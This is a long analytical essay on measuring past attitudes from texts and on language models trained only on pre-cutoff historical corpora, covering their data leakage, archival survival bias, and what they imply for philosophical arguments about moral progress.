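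A balanced corpus still contains only what publishers chose to print. Google Books holds an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published, and their authors came disproportionately from the upper classes. Books can also lag behind events. Pechenick and colleagues cite a study that found that events took about a decade to affect the emotional tone of literature, so an estimate for the 1940s could partly describe the mood of the 1930s.

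### Historical psychology and its tests

Researchers in historical psychology measure the attitudes of people who lived in the past. They point out that most psychologists study people alive today, many of them in rich Western countries, and that surveys go back only a few decades. Texts go back centuries and record a much wider range of human thought, so they can show when an attitude appeared and what was happening at the time.

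Some psychologists insist that a measure based on text be tested against evidence from outside the text. In 2022, Choi and colleagues built a list of words about threats and showed that the words' frequency in a century of American newspapers tracked real dangers such as violent conflicts and epidemics. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans checked their measure of social class in a century of books against surveys.

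Unlike a war, approval of working wives in 1870 left no records that are independent of people's opinions, so researchers have to test any measure of it against polls from later decades before applying it to earlier ones. The years around 1940 would be a hard test, because opinion of working wives seems to have changed abruptly when the country went to war. If a measure based on newspapers can't detect such a change, there is little reason to trust its results for 1870.

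The usual methods might well fail this test because they do some smoothing of their own. Most use ten-year blocks, which would hide all of Martin Luther King Jr.'s fall in the polls between 1963 and 1966. Xie and colleagues also rank words by fitting a straight line through 20 decades, so a word that fell and then recovered could appear unchanged. Newspapers would allow shorter periods because they contain enough text to train vectors every few years. Garg and colleagues did this for the New York Times from 1988 to 2005 and found that its association of Islam with terrorism rose after the attacks of 1993 and 2001.

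### Checking a chatbot against a decade

Once a measure has passed such tests, it could show which way a chatbot errs about a period. A researcher would have the chatbot write a large amount of prose as if in the 1900s, train vectors on it, and compute the same association as in the real text. Let $a_t$ be the association in real text from decade $t$, $a_{\text{now}}$ the association in recent text, and $m_t$ the association in the chatbot's imitation of decade $t$. Then

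$$E=\frac{m_t-a_{\text{now}}}{a_t-a_{\text{now}}}$$

is 1 if the chatbot has the size of the difference right. A value below 1 is a modernising error, and a value above 1 is caricature. In the invented example, competence had an association with women of −0.20 in the 1900s and −0.05 in the 1990s. Taking the later figure as the present one, a chatbot whose period prose gives −0.12 scores 0.47, so it shows about half of the real difference. One that gives −0.26 scores 1.4.

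The ratio is unreliable when past and present hardly differ, because its denominator is then close to zero. Training vectors also takes a lot of text. In a less demanding version, researchers would ask the chatbot to rank 50 traits by how strongly books of the 1900s linked them to men, then compare its ranking with one computed from the books.

The question has to be about books in either case, since authors and the public may have disagreed. The researcher should also avoid published examples such as "hysterical", since the chatbot's training data may include discussions of them.

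To test for smoothing, the researcher could ask a chatbot for portrayals from several decades. A chatbot that has learned only that prejudice declined would probably make portrayals of Black and white people more alike in 1900 than in 1800, even though they became less alike in the books.

Researchers have already used dated text in a similar way to test which word meanings models have learned. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a modern model given further training on texts from 1750 to 1820 retained word meanings that arose after that period. Values are harder to check because no record dates changes in them as a dictionary can date the first use of a word's new meaning.

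## Models trained only on texts from before a cutoff date

Word vectors can show which traits a decade's writers associated with women, but not why. In 2024 the social psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed training language models on the writings of past societies, then giving the models the surveys and experiments that psychologists give to living people. Several teams have since trained models only on texts from a past period, though mostly for other purposes.

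Varnum explained the idea of using language models to simulate people of the past in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study the dead usually have only indirect evidence, such as divorce records, crime figures and the language of books. Other researchers had used ChatGPT to simulate the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. A model trained on Roman writing might likewise simulate Romans, though Varnum expected the first attempts to go back only 100 or 150 years.

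The 0.9 is less encouraging than it looks. Researchers could calculate it only because real people had taken part in the same experiments, and no such results exist for Romans. ChatGPT also learned from a society in which many people write in public and psychologists publish their results.

Varnum proposes training new models because knowledge of later events can't be removed from present-day ones. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a present-day model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't help knowing that war followed. Training from scratch seems to help. Fittschen and colleagues found that small models trained only on texts from one period kept to the divisions between historical periods better than an existing model given further training on the same texts.

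### Building Talkie

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released Talkie, the largest model they knew of that was trained only on texts from before a cutoff date. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The corpus stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright protects most later work.

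All of this text began on paper, so the developers needed machine transcriptions. To test how much transcription errors matter, they trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, training on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems based on language models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, so the developers avoided them and are building their own system from period material.

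The developers then had to remove text written after the cutoff, because a library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. They built a classifier that checks each document for short sequences of words that don't belong in the period, and used it to filter the corpus.

Post-training was harder, because the usual collections of questions and answers would have taught Talkie to talk like a present-day assistant. The developers instead made question-and-answer pairs from old reference works with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, a letter-writing manual from 1900 and *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). The resulting model could hold a conversation, though not very well.

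Levine and colleagues then used present-day models to improve Talkie's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers to a range of requests, and they trained Talkie to give more of the kind Claude preferred. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A last round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this training influences Talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters spoke in listicles after training.

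Claude rated how well Talkie followed instructions, so training on those ratings may have had little effect on Talkie's values. But a judge that gives higher ratings to balanced and considerate answers could make Talkie's opinions milder than those in its sources. Nobody seems to have compared its opinions before and after this training.

Talkie's web-trained counterpart scored higher on standard knowledge tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the counterpart only as a base model, so the conversational Talkie has no matching modern chatbot for comparison.

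### Three other models

TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters, and almost 98% of its text comes from the Harvard Library books that Cargnelutti and colleagues released. For post-training, its developers required every example answer to consist of words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude wrote the first thousand questions to fit these answers, and people reviewed the questions. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions and produced 287,860 more.

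Present-day models still helped choose which question-and-answer pairs to keep, so the selection may favour passages that make sense to a modern reader. Restricting the vocabulary reduced the model's ability only slightly. One version of TypewriterLM, although much smaller than Talkie, followed instructions about as well on three of four measures.

Ranke-4B comes from Göttlich and colleagues' group at the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, it is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Researchers can therefore compare models with different cutoffs. If the developers trained them all in the same way, a difference between the 1929 and 1946 models' answers about working wives would reflect what people wrote during the Depression and the war.

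*Lüshi-1840* (Alex Liu, 2026) describes a much smaller model of Classical Chinese, with 983 million parameters and an intended cutoff of 1840. The available collections don't record when the books were written, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557 because his surname matched the dynasty's name. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 apart from scattered nineteenth- and twentieth-century material.

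For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified most of the books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Liu then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors' reigns, modern scholars or publishers.

| Model | Training text | Cutoff | Main precautions and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 | Filter for anachronistic phrases; surprise at dated events |
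| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens, English, from 1700 | 1913 | Rules that remove library stamps and web addresses; questions about 1,744 events |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | Five, from 1913 to 1946 | Latest possible date for each document; tests of later facts during training |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters, Chinese | 1840 | Re-dating of books; search for later names and dates; surprise at dated events |

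### Later text that gets through

Despite the filter, Talkie has information about events after 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, but gave the wrong year for two of them. Levine and colleagues say that the 7-billion-parameter version clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the released model also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

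One way to look for such leaks is to measure how improbable a model finds a description of an event. For a text of $B$ bytes (roughly, letters and spaces), its average surprise in bits is

$$h=-\frac{\log_2 P(\text{text})}{B}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Talkie's surprise at events from the *New York Times* rises after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. TypewriterLM's rises around 1913, while that of a modern Llama model stays fairly flat. These curves show that most later text is missing, but a few hundred stray documents would hardly move them.

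TypewriterLM's developers tested several period-only models on particular events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and add something that wasn't in the question. The conversational version of Talkie met this standard for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. It met a looser standard, which ignored the year, for nine of the later events. The best-scoring version of TypewriterLM met the strict standard for 6.2% of earlier events and the looser one for seven later events.

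So Talkie passed the strict test although its developers had seen it describe Roosevelt's presidency. Weak models pass even more easily. Grigorian and Yaghoobian's TimeCapsule model, trained on text from 1800 to 1875, showed no knowledge of later events, but by the strict standard it showed no knowledge of earlier events either.

TypewriterLM's developers found that the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from periodicals that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalogue gave only the year each series started, so the filter let the later volumes through.

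*A Language Model from 1913* warns that later social values may have leaked into the model and would be hard to detect. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act, for example, probably also contains attitudes to race from the 1960s. Asking the model about the law can reveal the leak, but no simple question can reveal the attitudes, because some people in 1913 also believed in racial equality. The paper also points out that a right answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a modern account of it, which is the kind of retrospective text a cutoff is supposed to remove.

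The Ranke-4B team worries about this too. Göttlich writes in iamwil's forum thread *History LLMs* (2025) that the team discards documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several. That would prevent the mistake with periodicals wherever the catalogue gives the later dates.

Liu's audit suggests how much later text can remain after careful cleaning. Liu searched the finished Chinese corpus for names and dates that the cleaning rules had not used, and found a 1921 afterword, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books that may date from after 1840. The four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus. None of Liu's tests of the model would have exposed this material.

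### The effective date

A cutoff sets the latest date in a corpus, but the typical text may be much older. One sign of this is that when the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie what year it was, its median answer was about 1860. Res Obscura also reports that Talkie sometimes gives the president as Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and sometimes as "Mr. Buchanan", with Mr. Lincoln expected to succeed him. Breen thinks of Talkie as a loose index of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century ideas.

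Breen suspects that the post-training is partly responsible. He thinks the base model learned the 1920s well, but that etiquette manuals shifted the chatbot towards the late Victorian period. This is an impression from using the model, and asking both versions for the date in comparable ways would test it. Breen suggests making other versions from different material, such as transcripts of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, which record the speech of people who seldom published anything.

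The wording of a prompt also affects which part of its period Talkie's output resembles. In Breen's trials, a capitalised "Discoveries" produced a rhyming poem in the style of Tennyson, and more modern wording produced something closer to the 1920s. This fits the account of a model as a weighted average of its sources. The answer to a neutrally worded question blends decades, so the attitudes in Talkie's answer about working wives may be closer to those of 1880 than of 1930, and a user cannot easily tell.

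Liu found a similar gap with a more controlled method. The test used an official history, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that narrates events year by year. Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise at each passage by a modern model's, to adjust for the passage's difficulty. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with other modern models, the ratio barely increased. But the rise was already under way in the 1820s because the court chronicles in the training corpus end in 1820, so Lüshi-1840's effective cutoff is about twenty years earlier than 1840.

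Liu also trained smaller models that differed only in their text. Adding court records and books from after 1840 made the corpus 2.7% larger and reduced the increase from 33% to 16%. A fairly small amount of well-chosen text can therefore change a model's knowledge of a few decades. This is encouraging for comparisons between models in the Ranke-4B family, but it also suggests that even a little leakage could do harm.

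### What the answers are evidence of

Even a perfectly dated corpus contains only what people wrote down, printed, kept and digitised. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) argues that period-only models capture the structure of surviving archives rather than simulating past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which genres they used and what later generations preserved. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims.

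An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose Talkie is given the sentence about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, and completes it with "improper, because she takes the place of a man who needs it".

A textual claim would be that surviving English writing from before 1931 often continues such a sentence with disapproval. Talkie's answer supports this claim fairly directly, especially if Talkie answers similarly many times, and researchers can check the claim by searching the corpus. They would still have to rule out leaked text and the influence of post-training.

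A discursive claim would be that people who argued in public about working wives around 1930 commonly said these women took jobs from men. To support that claim, researchers need to know who wrote the relevant passages, where and when, because Talkie may have learned the argument from a London magazine of the 1860s. Other writers took the opposite side, as the *New York Times Magazine* did in its 1923 feature.

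The claim about the whole population would be that most Americans in 1930 disapproved. That population includes factory workers who never wrote for publication and wives who took in sewing. Gallup's 1936 figure of 72% is consistent with this claim, but the Depression may have lowered approval that year. Talkie and the poll could agree even if Americans had been evenly divided in 1930.

Poibeau's objection arguably applies to all of history, since historians also work from surviving archives. But a historian who quotes a letter can say who wrote it and ask why it survived, whereas Talkie's answers come without a source. Breen is enthusiastic about these models but thinks they cannot replace reading primary sources and are better used as an introduction to them.

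The archive also covers some countries better than others. At a workshop that Göttlich and colleagues organised in Zurich, a researcher named Ahmad argued that period-only models are shaped by which texts survive, which are digitised and the dominance of a few languages, and may then reproduce colonial hierarchies. TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, comes almost entirely from American and British collections, so an Indian writer's view of British rule has little chance of affecting the model's answers.

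### Reweighting and outside records

Varnum conceded from the start that surviving text favours educated elites, and called this "a really vexing challenge". One suggested remedy is to reweight a model's answers, as pollsters do when too few young people reply. If $a_g$ is the model's estimate for group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the population, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{a}=\sum_g \pi_g\,a_g$$

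Reweighting works if the estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the population was highly educated and that 50% of them disapproved of working wives, while 70% of everyone else did. The true figure is 68%. A model that draws nine tenths of its answers from highly educated people would produce 52%. If it still produces the correct 70% when prompted to answer as a less educated person, weighting each group by its share of the population recovers the 68%.

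But a model trained mostly on educated writers may have learned about factory workers mainly from what those writers imagined they thought. If 90% of its answers as a factory worker are disapproving, the corrected figure is 86%, and the correction increases the error from 16 points to 18.

Varnum also suggested adjusting for what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. This assumes that class had much the same effects in 1900. If it didn't, the adjustment would bring present-day psychology into a model built to exclude it.

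The other remedy is to compare the model with different kinds of records, which some of the work at the Zurich workshop could supply. One project extracts religious language from British wills made between 1300 and 1850, and another classifies proverbs to measure values such as the work ethic. Wills mostly come from people with property, but this group differs from the people who published books. If a period-only model and the wills both showed religious feeling weakening in the same decades, they would be better evidence of that change together than either would be alone.

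Researchers can make such checks only where other records exist, and those records may answer the question without a model. The model would be useful for questions that the records don't cover. To trust it on those, researchers would need to see it succeed on many checkable questions of the same kind, including some where writers and the public are known to have disagreed.

### The measurements so far

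The only known direct comparison between a period-only model's moral views and opinion polls is small. Yakura and colleagues ran it as a side check on their experiment about moral decline. For each of their twelve unfinished sentences, they sampled Talkie's verdict 25 times and took the most common one. Eight of the sentences came from Gallup questions, and Talkie's most common verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of those.

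Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this hardly shows that Talkie reflects public opinion. Nor does it show that Talkie fails to reflect it, since the polls date from 1936 to 1969. The 1962 abortion question asked about particular cases, while Talkie's sentence was general, and leaving it out makes the result five of seven. Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on Talkie's voice and do not claim that it tests opinion in 1930.

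Talkie's answers were divided on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children. This is promising for studying disagreement, but it is unknown whether the answers were divided in the same proportions as the public.

It is also unclear which version of Talkie gave these answers. The paper says in one place that the model had no instruction tuning and in another that the deployed system was instruction-tuned. If it was the tuned version, Claude may have had some influence on the verdicts.

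Wording could be a problem for Varnum's plan to give modern surveys to models of past minds. Talkie responded to "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, so the researchers changed the phrase to "deliberately end a pregnancy". That misunderstanding was obvious from the answers, but a word that had slightly different moral associations in 1900 could distort a survey without anyone noticing.

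Other results concern language more than attitudes. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that their model links "time" with "factory" 2.1 times as strongly as a modern model does. This is a textual finding in Poibeau's sense, and it doesn't show whether Victorians welcomed or hated factory hours. Göttlich and colleagues write that models with a strict cutoff reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than prompting does, but they give no figures for this in their account of the workshop.

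Researchers could easily make a better-controlled measurement by giving the twelve sentences to Talkie's base model and its web-trained twin, although the models' training texts differ in genre and quality as well as date.

### What a cutoff fixes, and what it makes worse

A successful cutoff excludes knowledge of later events. A model with a 1913 cutoff can't make supporters of Prohibition sound less confident because the policy later failed, and it can't have picked up a caricature of Victorians from a website. Even an effective period prompt can't guarantee this for a present-day model. However, models trained this way have less general ability, which is why Talkie ranked first when Underwood and colleagues scored probabilities but did poorly when it had to generate text.

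Survival bias remains even with a cutoff. In the earlier worked example, where the true figure was 60%, a model trained without the retrospective text would output 70%, however the question was worded. That is much better than 89% but still ten points too high, and the cutoff also removes any careful later history that might have corrected the error.

Strict dating can add to the bias. Liu excluded 825 books because nobody could date them, and acknowledges that this puts poorly documented genres at a disadvantage. The Ranke-4B team drops doubtful documents, which may have the same effect. Ballad sheets and household recipe books often have no date, unlike parliamentary speeches, so the more carefully developers guard against later text, the more official their corpus is likely to become.

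A cutoff also keeps all the retrospective text written before it. Talkie's cutoff falls well after the flat-Earth stories of Draper and White but long before Russell's book tracing the myth. Someone who asks Talkie what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth may get the nineteenth-century mistake without most of the later corrections.

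## What a skewed record means for claims about moral progress

People who say morality has progressed compare the present with a past they know mostly from later accounts. Historians have distrusted this comparison for nearly a century. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who described the past as steady progress toward the present, a habit he named after the Whigs, the English party that saw itself as the party of liberty. These historians sorted historical figures into friends and enemies of progress, then praised the friends for results that hardly anyone at the time had wanted. For example, they credited Martin Luther and the Protestants with religious liberty. Butterfield argued that Protestants and Catholics alike had mostly wanted everyone to share one faith, and that toleration grew out of their failure to impose it on each other.

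Butterfield thought history became more Whig the more historians shortened it, because they cut the complications that led nowhere. That should worry anyone who asks a chatbot about the past, since encyclopedia articles are already abridgements and a chatbot that answers in a paragraph shortens them further.

In his essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner warned against reading later ideas into earlier texts. In the fourteenth century, Marsilius of Padua distinguished the role of a ruler from that of a people who make laws. This led modern commentators to debate whether he believed in the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after his death. Skinner argued that we can't say a writer meant something if the writer could never have accepted it as a description of what they meant. Researchers can make this mistake, a form of presentism,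 even when they read only texts from the period they are studying. They run the same risk when they apply modern lists of virtues and vices to books from 1810.

Both warnings are relevant to a recent philosophical argument that relies on the history of values as evidence, though neither shows that values have failed to improve.

### The argument from convergence

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses history to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can know them. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

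1. Over the centuries, societies around the world have moved toward liberal values on many issues, including slavery, war, torture, democracy and votes for women.
2. This can't be chance, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.
3. Explanations that leave out moral truth do badly. Genes change too slowly, "culture changed" doesn't explain why it changed in this direction, and a separate explanation for each issue makes their agreement a coincidence.
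4. In fields such as astronomy, where there are objective facts that people can discover, societies begin with different errors and gradually come to agree.
5. The best explanation is therefore that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly come to recognise this.

In Huemer's account, injustice leads to reform when a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours notice a moral error and persuade others. The next generation of reformers starts from the corrected view. John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, whose oaths he thought worthless, and later reformers dropped the exception. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, the abolition of an unjust practice is predictable.

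Skinner's warning applies to this use of Locke, which treats his exclusion of atheists as a failure to reach a later doctrine. But Locke gave a reason for the exclusion and may have considered his own doctrine complete.

### Which premise smoothing weakens

Smoothing mainly affects the claim in step 2 that values have moved in the same direction for centuries. If opinion on an issue moved up or down at random each decade, it would move the same way for twenty decades in a row about once in 524,000 tries, so a record of twenty advances would be strong evidence that something was driving the change. But at least fourteen of the twenty moves would go the same way about 12% of the time. If later writers forget six reversals and record fourteen advances and six reversals as twenty advances, most of the evidence comes from their error.

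Opinion doesn't really move like a coin toss, and large moves matter more than small ones, but reversals are not hard to find. English-language books portrayed Black and white people less alike in 1900 than in 1800. Attitudes to homosexuality may also have hardened before they softened. Huemer writes that it is "difficult to think of any issue" on which attitudes have moved the other way, but he also mentions that people raised in ancient Greece would have been more likely to accept homosexuality than people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities are today. The Greeks approved of particular kinds of relationship, though, so the modern category may not fit them.

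In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that there has been a general shift in the liberal direction. But he describes moral history as "full of twists and turns" and thinks the trend looks clear partly because of selection bias and a Western perspective.

A skewed record can also lead to a caricature of the past. To show that people once glorified war, Huemer quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola. The Nietzsche line is spoken by a character, and Huemer takes the Zola line from a history published in 2007. All three quotes may fairly represent something people said, but they don't show how common the attitude was. Bertha von Suttner's anti-war novel *Lay Down Your Arms* was published in 1889, a few years after the Nietzsche passage and two years before the one from Adams, and became a bestseller.

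A retrospective record can also hide evidence that would help Huemer. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that history shows change rather than convergence, since it isn't obvious that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. Convergence requires past societies to have differed from each other. If an account treats them all as equally illiberal, it hides those differences, and readers can't tell whether societies have grown more alike.

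### What laws and surveys can establish

The best reply on Huemer's behalf is that some of the change appears in records nobody has revised. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800 and is now illegal in every country. A statute has a date, and its wording stays the same when later generations change their minds. Hindsight also can't have produced the fall in disapproval of working wives from 72% in 1936 to 19% in 1994, because pollsters recorded both figures at the time.

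Summaries of legal records can still leave out reversals. Huemer took his dates for abolition and women's suffrage from Wikipedia, and for suffrage he used the first year in which women could vote in any election. That rule ignores any later loss of the vote. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776 and took the right away in 1807. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. A chart with one date per country would omit these reversals, even though the statutes record them.

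Laws also record what legislatures did, which may not match what people believed or how they behaved. With that caveat, the long-run change is well supported on several issues, but it is much less certain that the change was steady.

Step 3 would be open to dispute even if the trend were steady. Hopster argues that the changes fit together because they influenced each other. American campaigns for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and countries copied, pressured and negotiated with one another, most visibly over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Industrialisation and rising wealth affected many societies at once. Hopster also cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery, long after people had begun to dispute the morality of slavery. *Moral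 Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that views can converge for reasons unrelated to truth, so a realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons.

One can reject the realist conclusion and still believe in progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people's capacity for moral concern is flexible. People tend to restrict it to their own group when threatened by disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours, and can extend it to outsiders in safer conditions. Buchanan and Powell count that extension as progress without needing moral truth to explain it. *Moral Teleology* likewise explains progress through cultural evolution and rejects a realist account of it.

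Losing reversals from the record matters because these theories make different predictions about them. Buchanan and Powell would expect reversals to cluster in dangerous or poor times. The 1930s rules against employing wives fit that pattern, though one case picked after the fact is weak support. Realists can attribute reversals to bias, but Hopster finds that such explanations offer little historical insight.

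### Blame and what people could have known

A distorted record also affects whom people blame. A common defence of slaveholders is that nobody at the time knew better. If later accounts leave out the people who objected, that defence looks stronger than it should.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams attacked this defence in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994). She argued that its supporters have not shown that growing up in a slaveholding society makes a person unable to see that slavery is wrong. Often people could have found out but chose not to, either by avoiding questions or by accepting a convenient answer without examining it. She calls this affected ignorance.

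Miranda Fricker is more lenient. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (2010), she argues that we should blame people for failing to see a wrong only if they could have recognized it through the ordinary moral thinking of their time. If seeing it required an exceptional step beyond that thinking, we may be disappointed that they didn't take it, but it would be unfair to blame them. On her view, it matters how common dissent was, as well as whether there was any.

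In a well-documented early protest, four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, petitioned their fellow Quakers against slavery in 1688. They argued that the rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated applied whatever a person's descent or colour. They also pointed out that European travellers dreaded being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery, and asked how Christians who bought slaves were any better than the Turks. The local meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it passed the petition to a higher meeting, which sent it on to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to judge it. Philadelphia Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

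The Quakers who handled that petition had read an argument based on a principle they already accepted, and they set it aside. That looks a lot like affected ignorance, and they can't be excused on the ground that nobody had raised the question. The case against an ordinary Pennsylvanian slaveholder who never heard of the petition is weaker. Four signatures don't show that the petition's reasoning was routine, and the signers came from Dutch- and German-speaking communities with little experience of slavery. On Fricker's account, an ordinary slaveholder of this kind might deserve disappointment rather than blame.

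The record of the 1688 Germantown petition against slavery can mislead in both directions. The petition dropped out of sight until 1844, so for about 150 years a careful historian could have missed it. Histories now often call it the first organised protest against slavery in the English colonies, and a training corpus may mention it far more often than anyone did in 1700. A chatbot could therefore understate dissent when asked what colonists thought, and overstate it when asked about early opponents of slavery. Enslaved people had the strongest reason to object but published almost nothing in the colonies in 1688, and people who claim that "nobody knew better" usually leave them out.

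The amount of early dissent also matters for the convergence argument. If hardly anyone could see that slavery was wrong, its abolition looks more like a discovery. If many people saw it and slavery still continued for generations, economic and political explanations for abolition become more plausible.

### An experiment that changed people's picture of the past

A conversation with a language model can change how people see moral history. Yakura and colleagues showed this in their Time Machine Experiment of September 2026, a study of Talkie and the illusion of moral decline. They randomly assigned 121 people to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Before learning which model they would use, participants rated how much people value kindness and similar virtues now and how much people valued them a century ago. They repeated the ratings after two conversations with the model and four prediction questions,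 each of which allowed up to three attempts. The median session took 22 minutes.

The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the past from their rating of the present, so a negative score means perceived decline. The average rose by 0.87 points in the Talkie group, from −0.80 to 0.07, and by 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group, from −0.61 to −0.54. The change came from lower ratings of the past. The share who said outright that people valued morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% after talking with Talkie, and from 54% to 50% after talking with GPT-5.5.

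This is good evidence that the encounter persuaded people. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand in a way that would explain the result. But people can be persuaded of a wrong picture of the past, and the experiment had no correct answer to compare the ratings with. Nobody surveyed people in the 1920s about how much they valued kindness, and the surveys behind the original finding of an illusory moral decline don't go back that far.

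The conversations were also mostly about topics other than the values participants rated. The twelve possible prediction topics included contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high office, but not kindness or honesty. A participant who learned that Talkie's answers opposed interracial marriage, and then gave people of the 1920s a lower score for valuing kindness, made an inference that could be wrong, because people can value kindness highly and still deny it to outsiders.

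Two other results make it doubtful that participants were simply learning facts about the period. Those who predicted Talkie's verdicts more accurately did not revise their views noticeably more. The Talkie group also lowered its rating of people 20 years ago from 5.62 to 5.24, a larger drop than in the GPT-5.5 group, although Talkie's training text contains nothing about 2006. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people who lowered their rating for a century ago then adjusted their ratings for the years in between. If so, they were interpolating between the ends of a trend.

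A chatbot that played a cartoonish bigot from 1930 might have lowered the ratings just as much. To test whether the conversation made participants more accurate, researchers could ask them to estimate the results of old Gallup polls before and after it. They could include questions on which public opinion has barely changed, to identify participants who had merely learned to assume that the past was worse.

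### Systems meant to follow changing values

After talking with Talkie, one participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". *ProgressGym* starts from a similar concern. Developers train assistants on the preferences of people living now, and if those assistants influence enough users, today's moral mistakes could become harder to correct. The paper calls this value lock-in and proposes systems that learn from history how values change.

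ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, the researchers further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, and the resulting 18 models stand in for the people of the time. They used 5,104 questions to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers. The three tasks require an AI system to keep up with values as they change from century to century, anticipate the values of later centuries, and interact with simulated people whose values it can influence.

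Later text enters at nearly every stage. Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web before it saw any medieval writing. The researchers also instructed Mistral-7B, the present-day model that cleaned the historical texts, to translate old English into modern English. One sample dated 1269 is an English version of an allegory about Saint Francis and includes a transcriber's note about italics. When the researchers asked the larger thirteenth-century model how God and the King were related, it replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the King to be appointed by God. A medieval subject would more likely have said that God appointed the King than described the belief as a modern textbook would. The researchers acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

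The scoring in *ProgressGym* raises Butterfield's problem again. The paper describes its approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but two of the tasks use a "measure of progress" that gives more credit for resembling later centuries. By that measure, a society that became crueller over time would count as having progressed.

### How a wrong trajectory affects a forecast

To anticipate future values, the researchers fit a curve to past preferences and continue it. Let $\omega_n$ be the strength of the preference for one answer over another in century $n$. The simplest version draws a straight line through the last two centuries and continues it for one more:

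$$\tilde\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}$$

Suppose support for a practice was 40%, then 60%, then 50% in three successive centuries. A straight line through the last two figures predicts 40% for the next century. If a smoothed record gives the middle figure as 45%, the line predicts 55%, so the forecaster expects support to rise even though it had most recently fallen.

More elaborate curves can make this worse. The paper's general formula, applied to three centuries and a forecast two centuries ahead, gives

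$$\tilde\omega_{n+2}=6\omega_n-8\omega_{n-1}+3\omega_{n-2}$$

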